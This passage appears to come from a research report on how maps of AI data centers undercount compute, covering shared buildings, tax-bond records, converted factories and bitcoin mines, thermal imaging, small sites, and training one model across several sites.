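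JLL's figures also suggest a limit on how quickly AI companies can move into existing shared buildings. Only 1 percent of North American capacity was vacant at the end of 2025, mostly in small, scattered blocks that don't suit large AI deployments. Customers had already leased 92 percent of the capacity under construction. A company may find it easiest to put AI chips in a shared building where it already rents space.

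### The xAI cluster in Atlanta

X Corp., formerly Twitter, had rented space on the QTS campus at 1025 Jefferson Street for more than a decade. It bought 10,000 AI chips in April 2023, according to Data Center Dynamics, and later that year it asked the Development Authority of Fulton County for a tax break on $700 million of AI equipment. The board deadlocked 4–4 in December and approved the request 6–2 on January 23, 2024.

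Elon Musk's AI company xAI joined the deal later, Fortune reported in *Elon Musk's xAI is buying equipment—and getting a tax break* (Mathews, 2025), after obtaining the final agreement through a public records request. Both companies had bought equipment for the site, but it was unclear how they would divide the computing.

A month later, Business Insider reported the number of chips from documents submitted to Develop Fulton. Epoch AI's *xAI QTS Atlanta* (2026) uses those figures of 11,000 H100s and about 1,448 older A100s. It doesn't attribute the building's cooling to xAI, because other tenants share the building.

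Epoch AI lists 17 MW of IT power for the cluster, and the copy of its data at Globaïa has the unrounded figure, 17.32971 MW. The calculation starts from the maximum power of a server with eight chips, which is 10.2 kilowatts for H100s and 6.5 kilowatts for A100s:

H100 servers = 11,000 / 8 × 10.2 kW = 14,025 kW

A100 servers = 1,448 / 8 × 6.5 kW = 1,176.5 kW

IT power = (14,025 + 1,176.5) × 1.14 = 17,329.71 kW

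The factor of 1.14 is Epoch AI's usual allowance for other computing equipment. The result matches the unrounded figure to the last digit, so the power estimate appears to be calculated entirely from the chip counts and these standard values.

Without the chip counts, researchers might have assigned xAI the capacity of the whole building or the whole campus. They could make the second mistake because Epoch AI's definition allows neighboring buildings with the same operator to count as one data center. The table shows the error in each case, assuming the same mix of chips throughout.

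| Capacity assigned to xAI | IT power | Compute | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own chips | 17.3 MW | 11,470 H100e | None |
| The whole building | 72 MW | 47,700 H100e | 4.2 times |
| The whole campus | 278 MW | 184,000 H100e | 16 times |

These errors are much larger than the factor of 1.4 that Epoch AI expects for most of its power estimates. The campus figure would make this small cluster look comparable to Colossus 1 in Memphis, which has roughly 200,000 chips.

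Leaving the cluster off the map would have made the total 11,470 H100e too low, a smaller error than the overcount of about 36,000 H100e from assigning it the whole building. When researchers don't know a tenant's share of a building, assigning it the full capacity is more accurate than leaving it out only if the tenant uses more than half.

Power can also be estimated from floor space. Data Center Dynamics reported that X leased about 80,000 square feet, a third of the building's data center space. If X also used a third of the power, that would be 24 MW, 1.4 times the estimate for the AI cluster. X's ordinary servers could account for some of the difference. But the same article dates X's move into the building to around 2014, while Data Center Map lists the building as opening in 2020. Either the date or the address must be wrong, so the floor area may be wrong too.

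The start date is also uncertain. Epoch AI tentatively counts the cluster as operational from February 20, 2025, because Business Insider reported on it that month. But X's project lead told the Develop Fulton board in January 2024 that all but $200 million of the equipment had already reached the data center. Some of the chips may have been running for a year before Epoch AI's start date.

Satellite images can't settle this or show whether the entry is still accurate. Epoch AI found no significant change to the building in images from August 2025 and July 2026, but xAI could have expanded the cluster or moved the chips elsewhere without altering the outside. Kwanza Hall, Develop Fulton's chairman, told Mathews that Musk's companies were interested in expanding in the county.

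The cluster holds about 0.03 percent of the world's deployed AI compute, and filling the gap in Epoch AI's map would take roughly 1,700 clusters of this size. Shared buildings can explain a large part of that gap only if they house very many tenants this size or some much bigger ones.

### Tax and bond records as evidence

The Atlanta cluster is on the map because X wanted a lower property tax bill. Develop Fulton's *Supplemental Bond Resolution* (2024) describes an arrangement in which Develop Fulton authorizes up to $700 million in bonds and leases the equipment to X. X's rent covers the bond payments, which go back to X because X also buys the bonds. The county then taxes X's interest in the lease under an agreed valuation, so X gets a tax break without borrowing from an outside investor.

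The tenant has to apply in its own name at a public meeting, which is useful to researchers. Develop Fulton's *Minutes* (2024) record that the request was for equipment only. An AI researcher who commented on the proposal described it as a refit with no new construction, the kind of project that satellite images miss.

The fact sheet in Develop Fulton's *Preliminary Agenda* (2023) gives X's name, the address, the value of the equipment and its purpose, which includes training large language models. It also mentions that X had another data center in Portland, Oregon, which could be a lead to a second site. But it doesn't give the number of chips, their power or the floor space.

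The dollar figure is a poor substitute for chip counts when estimating power. Epoch AI's cost model uses $26 billion of servers and network equipment per gigawatt of IT power. At that rate, $700 million would buy equipment for 27 MW, about 1.6 times the estimate from the chip counts. X may have paid more per chip than the model's rate implies, or the total may include equipment outside the AI cluster. Using the building's capacity would still give a much larger error.

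Board papers may not name every company involved. The fact sheet names only X, and the January resolution covers X "or an affiliate thereof". Hall estimated that xAI joined the talks around spring 2024, but no one reported its involvement until Mathews obtained the agreement signed that December. A reader of the original board papers would have learned about the AI equipment but not about xAI's involvement.

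Other applicants are not named at first. At the same December 2023 meeting, the agenda included $1.69 billion in bonds for Edged, a data center landlord, and $100 million for equipment belonging to its tenant, Playdo LLC. An earlier resolution had listed Playdo only as "To-Be-Named Tenant". The item the board approved that day covered Edged's companies but not Playdo, according to Develop Fulton's record of the votes.

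Similar records exist elsewhere, but they vary in what they reveal. Doña Ana County (2025) in New Mexico asks bond applicants to estimate the cost of land, construction and equipment, but the public copy of the application for Project Jupiter, a planned data center campus, is redacted. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that Oregon had already given X tax breaks in Portland, so useful records may exist there too.

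Many tenants never file anything of this kind, some because they don't qualify. According to Compute Law Blog's *Florida special district and bond financing for AI data centers*, which cites a legislative analysis, Florida raised the threshold for its data center sales tax exemption from 15 MW of IT load to 100 MW. A cluster like xAI's would have met the old threshold on its own, but not the new one.

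Other tenants can benefit from incentives without applying, because the landlord applies instead. Edged promises in its fact sheet to pass any incentive on to the eventual tenants. The public record would then show the landlord's name, even though the tenants get the savings.

A tenant that could apply may also reasonably decide that the money isn't worth the attention, especially if it cares about secrecy. Develop Fulton estimated that X would save $10.1 million over ten years, or 1.4 percent of the value of the equipment. In return, X and xAI agreed to educational and community programs that would cost them about $300,000 a year, which reduces the net savings to roughly $7 million, or 1 percent. They also had to go through two contentious votes and more than a year of negotiations.

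A tax record can be strong evidence that a company has AI equipment at an address, but a missing record is very weak evidence that the company has none there. Researchers also can't estimate a total from the tenants they find this way, because nobody knows what fraction of tenants apply.

Job postings can provide leads where there are no tax records. Mathews found that xAI was advertising for a data center operations technician in Atlanta, and that three people on LinkedIn said they worked for the company there. Such evidence can point to a city, and perhaps to a landlord with space there, but researchers would still need a chip count or power figure from the tenant to add the site to a map.

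## Converted buildings and new chips in old halls

The xAI cluster in Atlanta went into a finished building, so satellite images showed no sign of it beforehand. The same problem can arise with any retrofit, the conversion of an existing building or data hall into space for AI chips.

The Federation of American Scientists lists eight stages that an analyst can follow at a new data center: clearing the site, planning the halls, laying foundations, putting up the steel frame, roofing, cladding, installing power and cooling equipment, and commissioning. A retrofit can skip the first six, and it may leave less paperwork because a company that keeps the shell may need only a permit for interior alterations. Analysts therefore get less warning. They also lose the images of a half-built hall, which sometimes show how many rows of racks it will hold.

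How much of a conversion remains visible depends on what the building already has. A factory or warehouse usually has little more than a floor and a roof, so the new owner has to add power and cooling. A bitcoin mine already has the power, and a data hall has both.

### Factories and warehouses

xAI's first data center, Colossus 1 in Memphis, was an Electrolux appliance factory until 2022. According to CommercialSearch's *SpaceX Pays $185M for Memphis Data Center*, an affiliate of the property company Phoenix Investors bought the 785,000-square-foot building in December 2023 for $35 million. Anyone who checked the property records that winter would have found a new landlord and nothing about AI.

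Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) dates the first visible work at the site, a new road, to April 24, 2024. The local chamber of commerce announced the project on June 5. By September 2, 131 days after the road appeared, the building had the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips and 139 MW of IT power. By Epoch AI's dates, Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta, a newly built campus, took 30 months to go from the first land clearing to the first working buildings.

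But xAI couldn't hide a project this large, because the factory had far too little electricity. The existing substation next to the site supplied 8 MW, according to utility figures that the Federation of American Scientists collected. xAI needed gas turbines, two new substations of roughly 150 MW each and rows of chillers, all outdoors. The Federation's analyst inferred from the last substation's size that it could deliver about 150 MW, which matched the utility's announcement.

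xAI's turbines were visible long before they had a permit. In August 2024 the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), which later sued xAI on behalf of the NAACP, asked the county health department for any permits and learned that it had none. According to SELC's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, the company applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025, and the county approved them on July 2. On April 9, before that approval, SELC announced that aerial photographs showed 35 turbines (*New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number*, 2025).

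The comparison of 35 turbines with 15 permitted ones is therefore slightly misleading. The Federation says an offer of 15 permits came in 2024, but if SELC's timeline is right, xAI had no permits at all when the aerial photographs were taken. SELC is a party to the dispute, but its dates are specific and easy to check.

A company that stayed within the factory's original 8 MW could have avoided most of this attention. At Epoch AI's usual peak PUE of 1.4, that supply would leave 5.7 MW for computing. With the same compute per megawatt as Fairwater Atlanta, it would support about 7,000 H100e, less than xAI has in its Atlanta cluster. So a converted factory is likely to be either small or conspicuous, unless it was something like an aluminum smelter that already had a huge power supply.

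Large conversions can still be hard to measure because their owners keep changing the equipment. In September 2025 xAI was replacing air-cooled chillers at Colossus 1 with cooling towers, and the third substation wasn't connected yet. Epoch AI lowered its figure for the site from 276,000 H100e to 209,000, then raised it back to 276,000 in November, though the chips were probably there throughout. In May 2026 Anthropic, which had agreed to rent the whole site, put it at more than 300 MW and 220,000 chips. Epoch AI's estimates were 340 MW and about 230,000 chips.

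xAI's later conversion in Southaven, Mississippi, happened even faster. The building is a former GXO Logistics warehouse of about 810,000 square feet, according to Cleanview, a company that tracks data center projects. Property records cited in Our Tupelo's *Is Elon Musk’s xAI adding another data center in DeSoto County* show that an xAI affiliate, MZX Tech, bought it on December 23, 2025. The Information reported the purchase a week later, partly from property records, and Musk posted about it the same day, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Buys Building to Expand ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2025).

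The Mississippi Governor's Office announced on January 8, in *Tech leader xAI investing more than $20 billion in Southaven* (2026), that xAI was retrofitting the building and expected to start operating in February. CNR's *1.2-Gig Musk Data Center Rises in Southhaven, Mississippi* reports that the first phase started that month. If so, xAI was running AI chips in the warehouse less than ten weeks after buying it.

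Construction permits wouldn't have helped anyone find the site. State inspectors who visited in July 2026 noted that work seemed to have begun around the start of the year, but the property's last stormwater permit for construction had expired in 2023 (Broadband Breakfast, *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges*, 2026). The governor had been advertising the project for six months by the time of the inspection.

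The power supply was again much easier to see. xAI had bought a former Duke Energy power plant site nearby and filled it with gas turbines. *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027* (Nguyen, 2026) reports an agreement with the state to remove 69 temporary units. *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026) reports that in November the state's permit board upheld a permit for 41 permanent ones. But the plant also supplies Colossus 2, across the state line in Memphis, so counting its turbines gives a rough total for the complex and doesn't show how much power goes to the warehouse.

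Colossus 2, which combines an existing building with new ones, is a good test of how well outdoor equipment indicates a large site's capacity. In September 2025 it had 121 air-cooled chillers, enough for about 200 MW according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). SpaceX later disclosed in a stock market filing that the first cluster there had about 210 MW of computing power. Musk announced in January 2026 that the site had reached 1 GW, but satellite images showed only about 350 MW of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Epoch AI puts the site near 1 GW only in June.

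| Site | Starting point | First known work | First AI computing | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Atlanta | Undeveloped land | April 2023 | October 2025 | 30 months |
| Colossus 2 | Existing building plus extensions | February 2025 | October 2025 | Under 8 months |
| Colossus 1 | Factory | April 2024 | August 2024 | Under 4 months |
| Southaven | Warehouse | Around January 2026 | February 2026 | 1–2 months |

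Retrofitting explains only part of these differences. The three fast projects all belong to xAI, which builds unusually quickly even on undeveloped land.

### Bitcoin mines

Bitcoin mines are halls full of specialized computers, and AI developers want them mainly for their power connections. Several companies that now build or run AI data centers started out in cryptocurrency mining, including Applied Digital, Core Scientific, CoreWeave, Crusoe and IREN, according to the Uptime Institute.

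Core Scientific's site in Denton, Texas, is a well-documented conversion. The company opened a cryptocurrency mine there in 2022, on city land beside a gas-fired power plant, according to Baxtel's *Core Scientific*. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX* uses a state licensing record to date the start of the conversion to November 1, 2024. CoreWeave has contracted for 260 MW, and Epoch AI estimates that the site now has 262 MW of IT power and 253,000 H100e. The northern halls were fully running by early 2026, more than a year after work began, and the southern halls followed later that year. The conversion took much longer than xAI's, so reusing a building doesn't guarantee a short warning time.

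Epoch AI expects the site to reach 282 MW. Lockwood's *AI datacenters* gives the site's total power as 394 MW, which comes to 281 MW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.4. Epoch AI's projection may therefore be based on a published total for the site, with images used mainly to date the construction.

A substation is weak evidence that a former cryptocurrency mine has been converted to AI, because the miners needed one too. New cooling equipment and backup generators are better evidence. Mining can stop when the power does, so a mine has little need for backup, and a new row of diesel generators beside one suggests that the owner has found a customer who needs uninterrupted power.

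Mines are also easier to track than warehouses because there are few large ones. The US Energy Information Administration estimated that about 137 were operating in the country in 2023, according to CARNM's *Data center developers are zeroing in on a new target*, and not all of them are suitable for AI. Researchers could check a list of that size several times a year.

Converted mines can hold a significant amount of compute, but one developer's portfolio is small compared with the compute missing from the map. Core Scientific billed customers for 485 MW of capacity in the third quarter of 2026, according to NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (2026). At Denton's ratio of compute to power, that would support roughly 470,000 H100e, a little over 1 percent of the world's deployed AI compute. More than half of that would be at Denton, which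 is already on the map.

### Meta's mix of buildings in New Albany

Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio, began as a conventional data center in 2017, and Meta turned to AI there in early 2025, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026) now covers 27 buildings spread along a business park, including Meta's own data halls, weatherproof tents, and colocation halls from QTS and Vantage. Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster* adds that Meta has connected rented capacity elsewhere in the region to the same cluster.

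No single method works for all of these. Epoch AI used land use maps, turbine permits and images of cooling equipment, and for one building it had to assume a typical delay between finishing the roof and starting operation.

Epoch AI's estimates for Prometheus have been unstable. Soon after the map's launch in November 2025, 404 Media reported them as 691 MW and $18 billion spent so far. Epoch AI's current timeline lists 76 MW of IT power and $2.9 billion for that autumn. The two power figures may not be comparable, since 691 MW could be total facility power, but Epoch AI appears to have since cut its cost estimate for that period to about a sixth of the earlier figure.

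The tents are new construction, but they too shorten the warning time. Meta began clearing land for the northern group in June 2025, and one of those tents had a complete roof by mid-October. The gas plants to power them took longer. On August 31, 2026, only four tents on the whole site were running. The current map shows Prometheus at 676 MW, which assumes that two gas plants were fully running by November 30. Epoch AI based that date on planning documents and on drone images from early September.

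### Replacing the chips in an existing hall

A retrofit is hardest to detect when it happens inside an existing data hall. The hall already has power, cooling and generators, so its owner may be able to replace the servers without changing anything outside.

The xAI cluster in Atlanta shows how much difference new chips could make. It has 11,470 H100e on 17.3 MW, mostly from H100s. Fairwater Atlanta uses newer B200 chips:

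Fairwater Atlanta = 769,000 H100e / 636 MW = 1,209 H100e per MW

xAI's space with the same ratio = 17.3 MW × 1,209 = about 21,000 H100e

Compute would rise by more than 80 percent at the same power, even though the number of chips would fall from 12,448 to around 8,200, because each B200 is much faster.

Total heat would stay the same too, so the existing chillers might be enough, depending on the servers. Nvidia sells both air-cooled B200 servers and much denser liquid-cooled racks. The liquid-cooled racks might require some new equipment outside, but far less than Colossus 1 needed.

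The map would probably miss such a change. Epoch AI usually infers chip types from when a building began operating, and later purchases don't alter that date. In Atlanta the original chips are known, but the exterior, which Epoch AI recorded as unchanged, would look the same even if xAI had replaced every server.

The gain depends on which generations are involved:

| Site or part of site | Main chips | H100e per MW |
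|---|---|---|
| xAI in Atlanta | H100, A100 | 662 |
| Colossus 1, first 200,000 chips | H100, H200 | 719 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | B200 | 1,209 |
| Meta Prometheus | B300 | 1,138 |

Replacing H100s with B200s nearly doubles the compute per megawatt, but replacing B200s with B300s doesn't raise it. This is partly because H100e measures 8-bit performance, while Nvidia designed the B300 mainly to be faster at 4-bit calculations, which are useful for running finished models. An owner could therefore make a worthwhile upgrade without raising the site's total on the map.

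It's unclear how often companies replace working AI chips. They have the strongest reason to do so when power is scarce, because new chips could get more compute from the same electricity. But a company with spare power elsewhere would do better to install the new chips there and keep both sets running. At Epoch AI's estimated prices, 8,200 chips in GB200 systems would cost about $270 million to $340 million, and using them to replace xAI's existing chips would add only about 9,500 H100e.

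At Colossus 1, xAI seems to have preferred adding chips to replacing old ones. In July 2025 it installed 30,000 B200s alongside the 200,000 older chips, which raised the site's compute by 38 percent and its power by 22 percent. Anthropic's figure of more than 220,000 chips in May 2026 suggests that nearly all the older ones were still there. Replacing all the older chips with B200s would bring the site to roughly 411,000 H100e on the same 340 MW.

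Halls that never held AI chips could produce larger errors. If Microsoft or Google replaced the ordinary cloud servers in a 17 MW hall with B200s, the hall's AI compute would go from zero to about 21,000 H100e, and the building might not be on the map. Many halls that could be refitted this way opened before 2024, which puts them outside the map's usual scope.

Even so, refits are unlikely to explain the whole gap. By the central estimate, the map is missing nearly 8 million H100e of recent chips in the United States. At Fairwater Atlanta's ratio of power to H100e, those chips would need 6.6 GW, about a sixth of JLL's 39 GW total for North American data centers. It's hard to believe that owners have refitted that much without anyone reporting where. A few percent is much more plausible, and each 1% of JLL's total would hold about 470,000 H100e.

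### Amazon's standard building

According to Epoch AI, Amazon's standard data center can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors, even though it has no obvious cooling fans. Its cooling system is hard to analyze from above, and Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover it.

Researchers can still recognize the building by its shape, which is how they matched the site in Mississippi to one in Indiana. But Amazon can use the same design for ordinary cloud computing, so an old building may look the same after it switches to Trainium. An air permit would help estimate the building's power but wouldn't identify its chips.

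This should become less of a problem at new sites. Epoch AI expects the design to become less viable as each rack of AI hardware uses more power. For older buildings, researchers will still need disclosures from Amazon or its suppliers.

### What thermal images can show

Thermal cameras measure infrared radiation, so they can show which equipment is hot and probably running, but they can't identify the chips or the company using them. A former bitcoin mine may have been just as hot before its conversion, and a hall drawing 17.3 MW gives off the same heat whether it holds 11,470 or 21,000 H100e.

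Thermal imaging has produced its clearest results so far on gas turbines, whose exhaust is extremely hot. After photographs showed 35 turbines at Colossus 1, the mayor of Memphis claimed that only 15 were running, which ordinary photographs could not confirm or disprove. SELC commissioned a second flight with a thermal camera on April 24, 2025, and found more than 30 in operation.

The news organization Floodlight flew a thermal drone near the Southaven power plant the following winter. Its reporter, Evan Simon, described the work to Gillies in *Inside the reporting*. He consulted three experts, including a former head of air enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency, before concluding from the heat images that at least 15 turbines were running. Emails between xAI's consultants and state regulators showed that a total of 27 were on the site.

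Simon spent months preparing the flight. He needed a drone license and legal airspace, and he had to keep the drone in sight. A winter storm delayed him by about a week. At a nearby park, the height limit kept him from seeing over the trees, so he flew from the backyard of a resident across the street. A drone is a good way to answer a specific question about a known site, but nobody could search a state for converted warehouses this way.

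The best test involving data halls comes from New Albany. In May 2026 a group of Meta's tents looked structurally complete, but construction was still going on around them. Infrared drone video from the company RAAD on August 31 showed bright roof vents on four of the six tents and dark vents on the other two. In the same video, turbines providing 138.8 MW of the adjacent power plant's 200 MW capacity appeared to be running. Epoch AI compared the share of tents with bright vents (67 percent) with the share of turbine capacity that appeared to be running (69 percent).

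This is good evidence that four tents were running, but weaker evidence of how much power they used. A turbine can run below its rated output, and a warm vent doesn't show whether a hall is full. Both percentages come from the same video, with no meter reading or company figure to check them against. The tents were also unusually easy to assess because each had its own vents and they all shared a nearby power plant. In a colocation building, the landlord's chillers would mix the heat from every tenant.

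Satellites could cover more sites than drones, but the public evidence for them is weaker. In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), the British company SatVu advertises thermal images with a resolution of 3.5 meters and claims they can show which cooling units and substation equipment are active, often days or weeks before a company announces that a site is live. At that resolution, one pixel covers about 12 square meters, so a row of large chillers might be visible, but individual fans would not.

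These claims are marketing aimed at investors. SatVu published them in January 2026, eleven weeks before launching its second satellite, HotSat-2. The company's example is a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, but it offers no comparison with the site's actual power use. SatVu also promises monitoring "regardless of weather", although clouds block thermal infrared. Each image covers 16 square kilometers, which is enough for a known campus but small for a search.

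No independent test of SatVu's data center images seems to be public. The Federation of American Scientists expects useful signatures from buildings and other infrastructure to be visible at 3.5-meter resolution, but left testing to future research. A convincing test would compare a series of images with metered power at several sites, including a shared building and a hall whose owner had just replaced the chips.

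## Capacity spread over many smaller sites

Maps can also mislead when a company spreads its AI chips over many sites. Some sites are so small that nobody looks for them, which makes the map's total too low. Others appear as separate data centers, although their owner has linked them by fiber and can run one AI workload across several of them. Listing them separately doesn't change the total, but it understates how much computing the company can use for a single model.

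### Why sites below 100 MW are hard to find

At Fairwater Atlanta's ratio of compute to power, one million H100e need about 830 MW:

IT power = 1,000,000 H100e / 1,209 H100e per MW = 827 MW

Number of 50 MW sites = 827 / 50 = 16.5, so 17 sites

That much capacity on one campus would make a data center the size of Abilene. If it were spread over 17 sites, each would fall below the map's usual threshold of 100 MW and hold about 60,000 H100e, or 0.16 percent of the world's deployed AI compute.

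Small sites get less news coverage and are less likely to appear in other sources that list large campuses. One such source is a list of new loads that the grid operator MISO published in 2024, which Epoch AI uses as a source for two campuses in Cedar Rapids, Iowa.

Small sites have permits too, but they are harder to use. A site with 50 MW of IT power needs about 70 MW in total at a peak PUE of 1.4. Backing all of it up would take about 25 diesel generators of the size in Vantage's Virginia application, so the site would normally need an air permit. But a conventional data center of the same size needs the same permit, which usually includes nothing about chips. Without a lead, researchers would have to go through every data center permit in a state, including many unrelated to AI.

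Smaller AI sites are also hard to identify in satellite images. Colossus 2 had 121 chillers for about 200 MW in September 2025. At that ratio, a 50 MW site needs about 30 chillers, which can fit on one roof. An ordinary cloud data center could have just as many.

Small sites also take more work to map per unit of compute. Researchers have to collect images, permits and dates for a small site much as they do for a huge one, and they would need about 14 small sites to match the compute of Amazon's New Carlisle campus. Epoch AI is expanding its use of satellite images and other data to find more small sites. AI tools that search permit databases may reduce the work.

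### How much compute small sites hold

The most detailed size distribution comes from Epoch AI's own map, which is biased toward large sites. In September 2026, Epoch AI published the IT power of each site over time. Adding up the sites that were running by then gives 69 sites and 13.3 GW:

| IT power of site | Sites | Combined IT power | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 MW | 23 | 1.4 GW | 61 MW |
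| 100–199 MW | 23 | 3.5 GW | 151 MW |
| 200–399 MW | 17 | 4.5 GW | 262 MW |
| 400 MW or more | 6 | 3.9 GW | 655 MW |

Sites under 100 MW made up a third of the entries but only 11 percent of the power. Several of them are expected to grow past 100 MW. CoreWeave's site in Ellendale, North Dakota, had 68 MW, but Epoch AI expects it to reach 400 MW in June 2027. Small sites' true share of the power must be higher than 11 percent, because the researchers look for large sites first, but we can't work out from the map how much higher.

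CoreWeave had more than 850 MW of active power across 43 data centers, or about 20 MW each, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. Epoch AI's data included only four running CoreWeave sites at the end of 2025, with a combined 204 MW, or about 24 percent of the company's power. The other 39 data centers would have averaged 17 MW, about the size of the xAI cluster in Atlanta.

This comparison is rough. CoreWeave may count two buildings on one campus as two data centers. Its active power figure may also include cooling, in which case the mapped share would be higher. A few sites that the map first lists in early 2026 may have been running before then.

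By mid-2026, CoreWeave's active power had grown to 1.5 GW, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave reports $2.58 billion Q2 2026 revenue amid infrastructure expansion*. The map then had seven CoreWeave sites totaling 548 MW, or 679 MW including a part of the Denton site that Epoch AI dates to July 3. That is 37 to 45 percent of CoreWeave's active power. CoreWeave added nearly 500 MW in the second quarter, roughly half of it at three or four mapped sites, including Denton and the 132 MW Helios site. The company started with many small leases but now seems to be growing mainly at larger sites.

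The rest of CoreWeave's fleet, roughly 820 to 950 MW, equals about 5 percent of the 17.7 GW that the map seems to be missing. Filling the gap would take around 20 fleets of that size. Dozens of other neoclouds exist, but most are probably much smaller than CoreWeave, so their small sites are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Mid-sized sites belonging to the largest companies could explain more. Google had 17 running sites on the September map, more than any other company, averaging 194 MW each. The largest, in New Albany, Ohio, had only 14 percent of their combined power. A company that builds this way could easily have many more sites slightly too small or too old for the map.

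### Where one data center ends

Any count of small sites depends on how a site is defined. Epoch AI groups buildings that share a chip owner or an operator, using 10 km as a rule of thumb rather than a hard limit.

This rule groups buildings that look unrelated from above. Prometheus is a single entry because Meta owns the chips in all 27 buildings, which include tents and rented halls.

The rule also separates sites that a company could easily use together. Google has a 237 MW site in each of Omaha, Papillion and Council Bluffs, all in the same metropolitan area. Together they had 711 MW in September, more than Fairwater Atlanta. Google's three sites around Columbus, Ohio, had 893 MW, nearly as much as Colossus 2. If Google connects the sites in either area, the map's ranking understates the size of the company's largest cluster.

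Epoch AI has to decide what counts as one data center even at a single location. In June 2026, it listed one data center at Lake Mariner in New York State and named Fluidstack as the chip owner. By September, it had split the listing into a 58 MW site whose chips belong to Core42 and a 42 MW site that Anthropic uses. A split like this can turn one 100 MW site into two sites below the threshold without any physical change.

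Abilene is a larger example. Epoch AI lists Oracle's eight buildings there separately from Crusoe's expansion, where Microsoft will own the chips. In June, Epoch AI projected that the expansion would reach 1.5 million H100e in November 2027. The two entries would then total about 2.5 million.

Separate entries help anyone who wants to know what Oracle or Microsoft controls, but someone studying the strain on the local grid would want a single entry. Readers can't infer the size of a training run from either version because, as Epoch AI points out, a company may divide one data center among several jobs or combine several campuses for one job.

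### Training one model at several sites

The simplest way to train a model at several sites is data parallelism, in which every site has a full copy of the model. In each training step, each site processes its share of a large batch of text and computes a gradient, which contains one small correction for every parameter. The sites then exchange and combine their gradients and make the same update, so all the copies stay identical.

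Google trained its first Gemini model across multiple data centers. Lockwood's *Multicluster training* explains that Google grouped TPUs into "superpods" of 4,096, each holding one copy of the model, and connected the superpods within and across data centers. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* notes that the number of sites and the distance between them are unclear. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* says the later Gemini 2.5 was trained across several data center buildings near each other.

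Distance alone doesn't slow training much. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters on about 3,000 chips, split between two data centers roughly 1,000 km apart. Training ran at more than 96 percent of the speed reached in a single data center. But this was a small test by current standards; Abilene has about 400,000 chips.

To find out whether the method would work for a much larger run, Epoch AI designed a hypothetical 10 GW cluster. It consists of 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and 4,800 km of fiber connects them in a ring. The cluster trains a model with 72 trillion parameters for 100 days:

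Number of steps = 2,000 trillion tokens / 1.1 billion tokens per batch = 1.8 million

Time per step = 100 days / 1.8 million = 4.8 seconds

Epoch AI wanted the exchange of gradients to add no more than 5 percent to the training time, so each exchange had to finish in about a quarter of a second. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient is 144 terabytes. Sending it over a 6-petabit-per-second link takes 0.19 seconds, and the signal needs another 0.024 seconds to travel around the ring. The total is about 0.22 seconds, just within the limit.

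Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. Yet Epoch AI estimates that the whole network would cost $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. The training run would take at most five days longer than on a single campus.

Every site in this scenario has at least 300 MW, so researchers would have a good chance of finding them all. The map would be misleading mainly because it would show 23 medium-to-large data centers rather than one enormous cluster.

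### The Fairwater network

Microsoft's two Fairwater sites, the best-known example of such a network, are about 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* A signal in fiber covers that distance in about 6 milliseconds, a small fraction of a training step that lasts several seconds.

Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated network that connects the Fairwater sites to each other and to older AI supercomputers. Microsoft added over 120,000 miles of fiber across the United States in a year. It says it did so because large training jobs are quickly outgrowing the power and space at any single facility.

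Microsoft presented the connected system in November 2025, well before both sites were running at scale. Epoch AI dates the first working AI capacity in Wisconsin to April 2026. Although these dates can be off by several months, Microsoft was probably describing a plan for joint training more than something it was already doing.

Outsiders can't easily check how Microsoft uses the network. Fiber doesn't show up in satellite images the way a cooling plant does, and Microsoft built only some of these cables new and repurposed others it had acquired years earlier. Spending is a better clue. According to Transformer, Dylan Patel of the research company SemiAnalysis has said that Microsoft signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centers. But a fiber contract doesn't show whether the traffic will be gradients, customer data or backups.

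In June 2026, Epoch AI wrote that training clusters spanning several campuses were uncommon and that companies had demonstrated them only below frontier scale. For now, the combined capacity of the two Fairwater sites is the upper limit for a cluster Microsoft could form from them, and it may be much larger than any cluster Microsoft has used.

### Training with rare exchanges

Other methods work over much slower connections by exchanging data less often. The best known is DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites combine their changes. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) explains that this cuts the required bandwidth by a factor of 500 with only a small loss in performance. Sending each number with fewer bits reduces the required bandwidth further.

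The loss grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. Epoch AI naively extends this to 10,000 participants and gets a factor of 6. The same calculation for the 17 sites of 50 MW gives:

Loss factor = 1.5^(log 17 / log 8) = 1.74

One million H100e spread over these sites would then be equivalent to about 575,000 H100e on one campus, which is still more compute than Fairwater Wisconsin has.

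Newer results suggest the penalty could be smaller. Google DeepMind (2026) used a method called Decoupled DiLoCo to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions. The connections had only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing links between data centers can often provide. Google DeepMind reports that training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization, and that models trained this way matched conventionally trained ones on benchmarks.

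*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) also compares how much bandwidth two data centers would need to keep their chips busy 90 percent of the time while training a model with 5 billion parameters:

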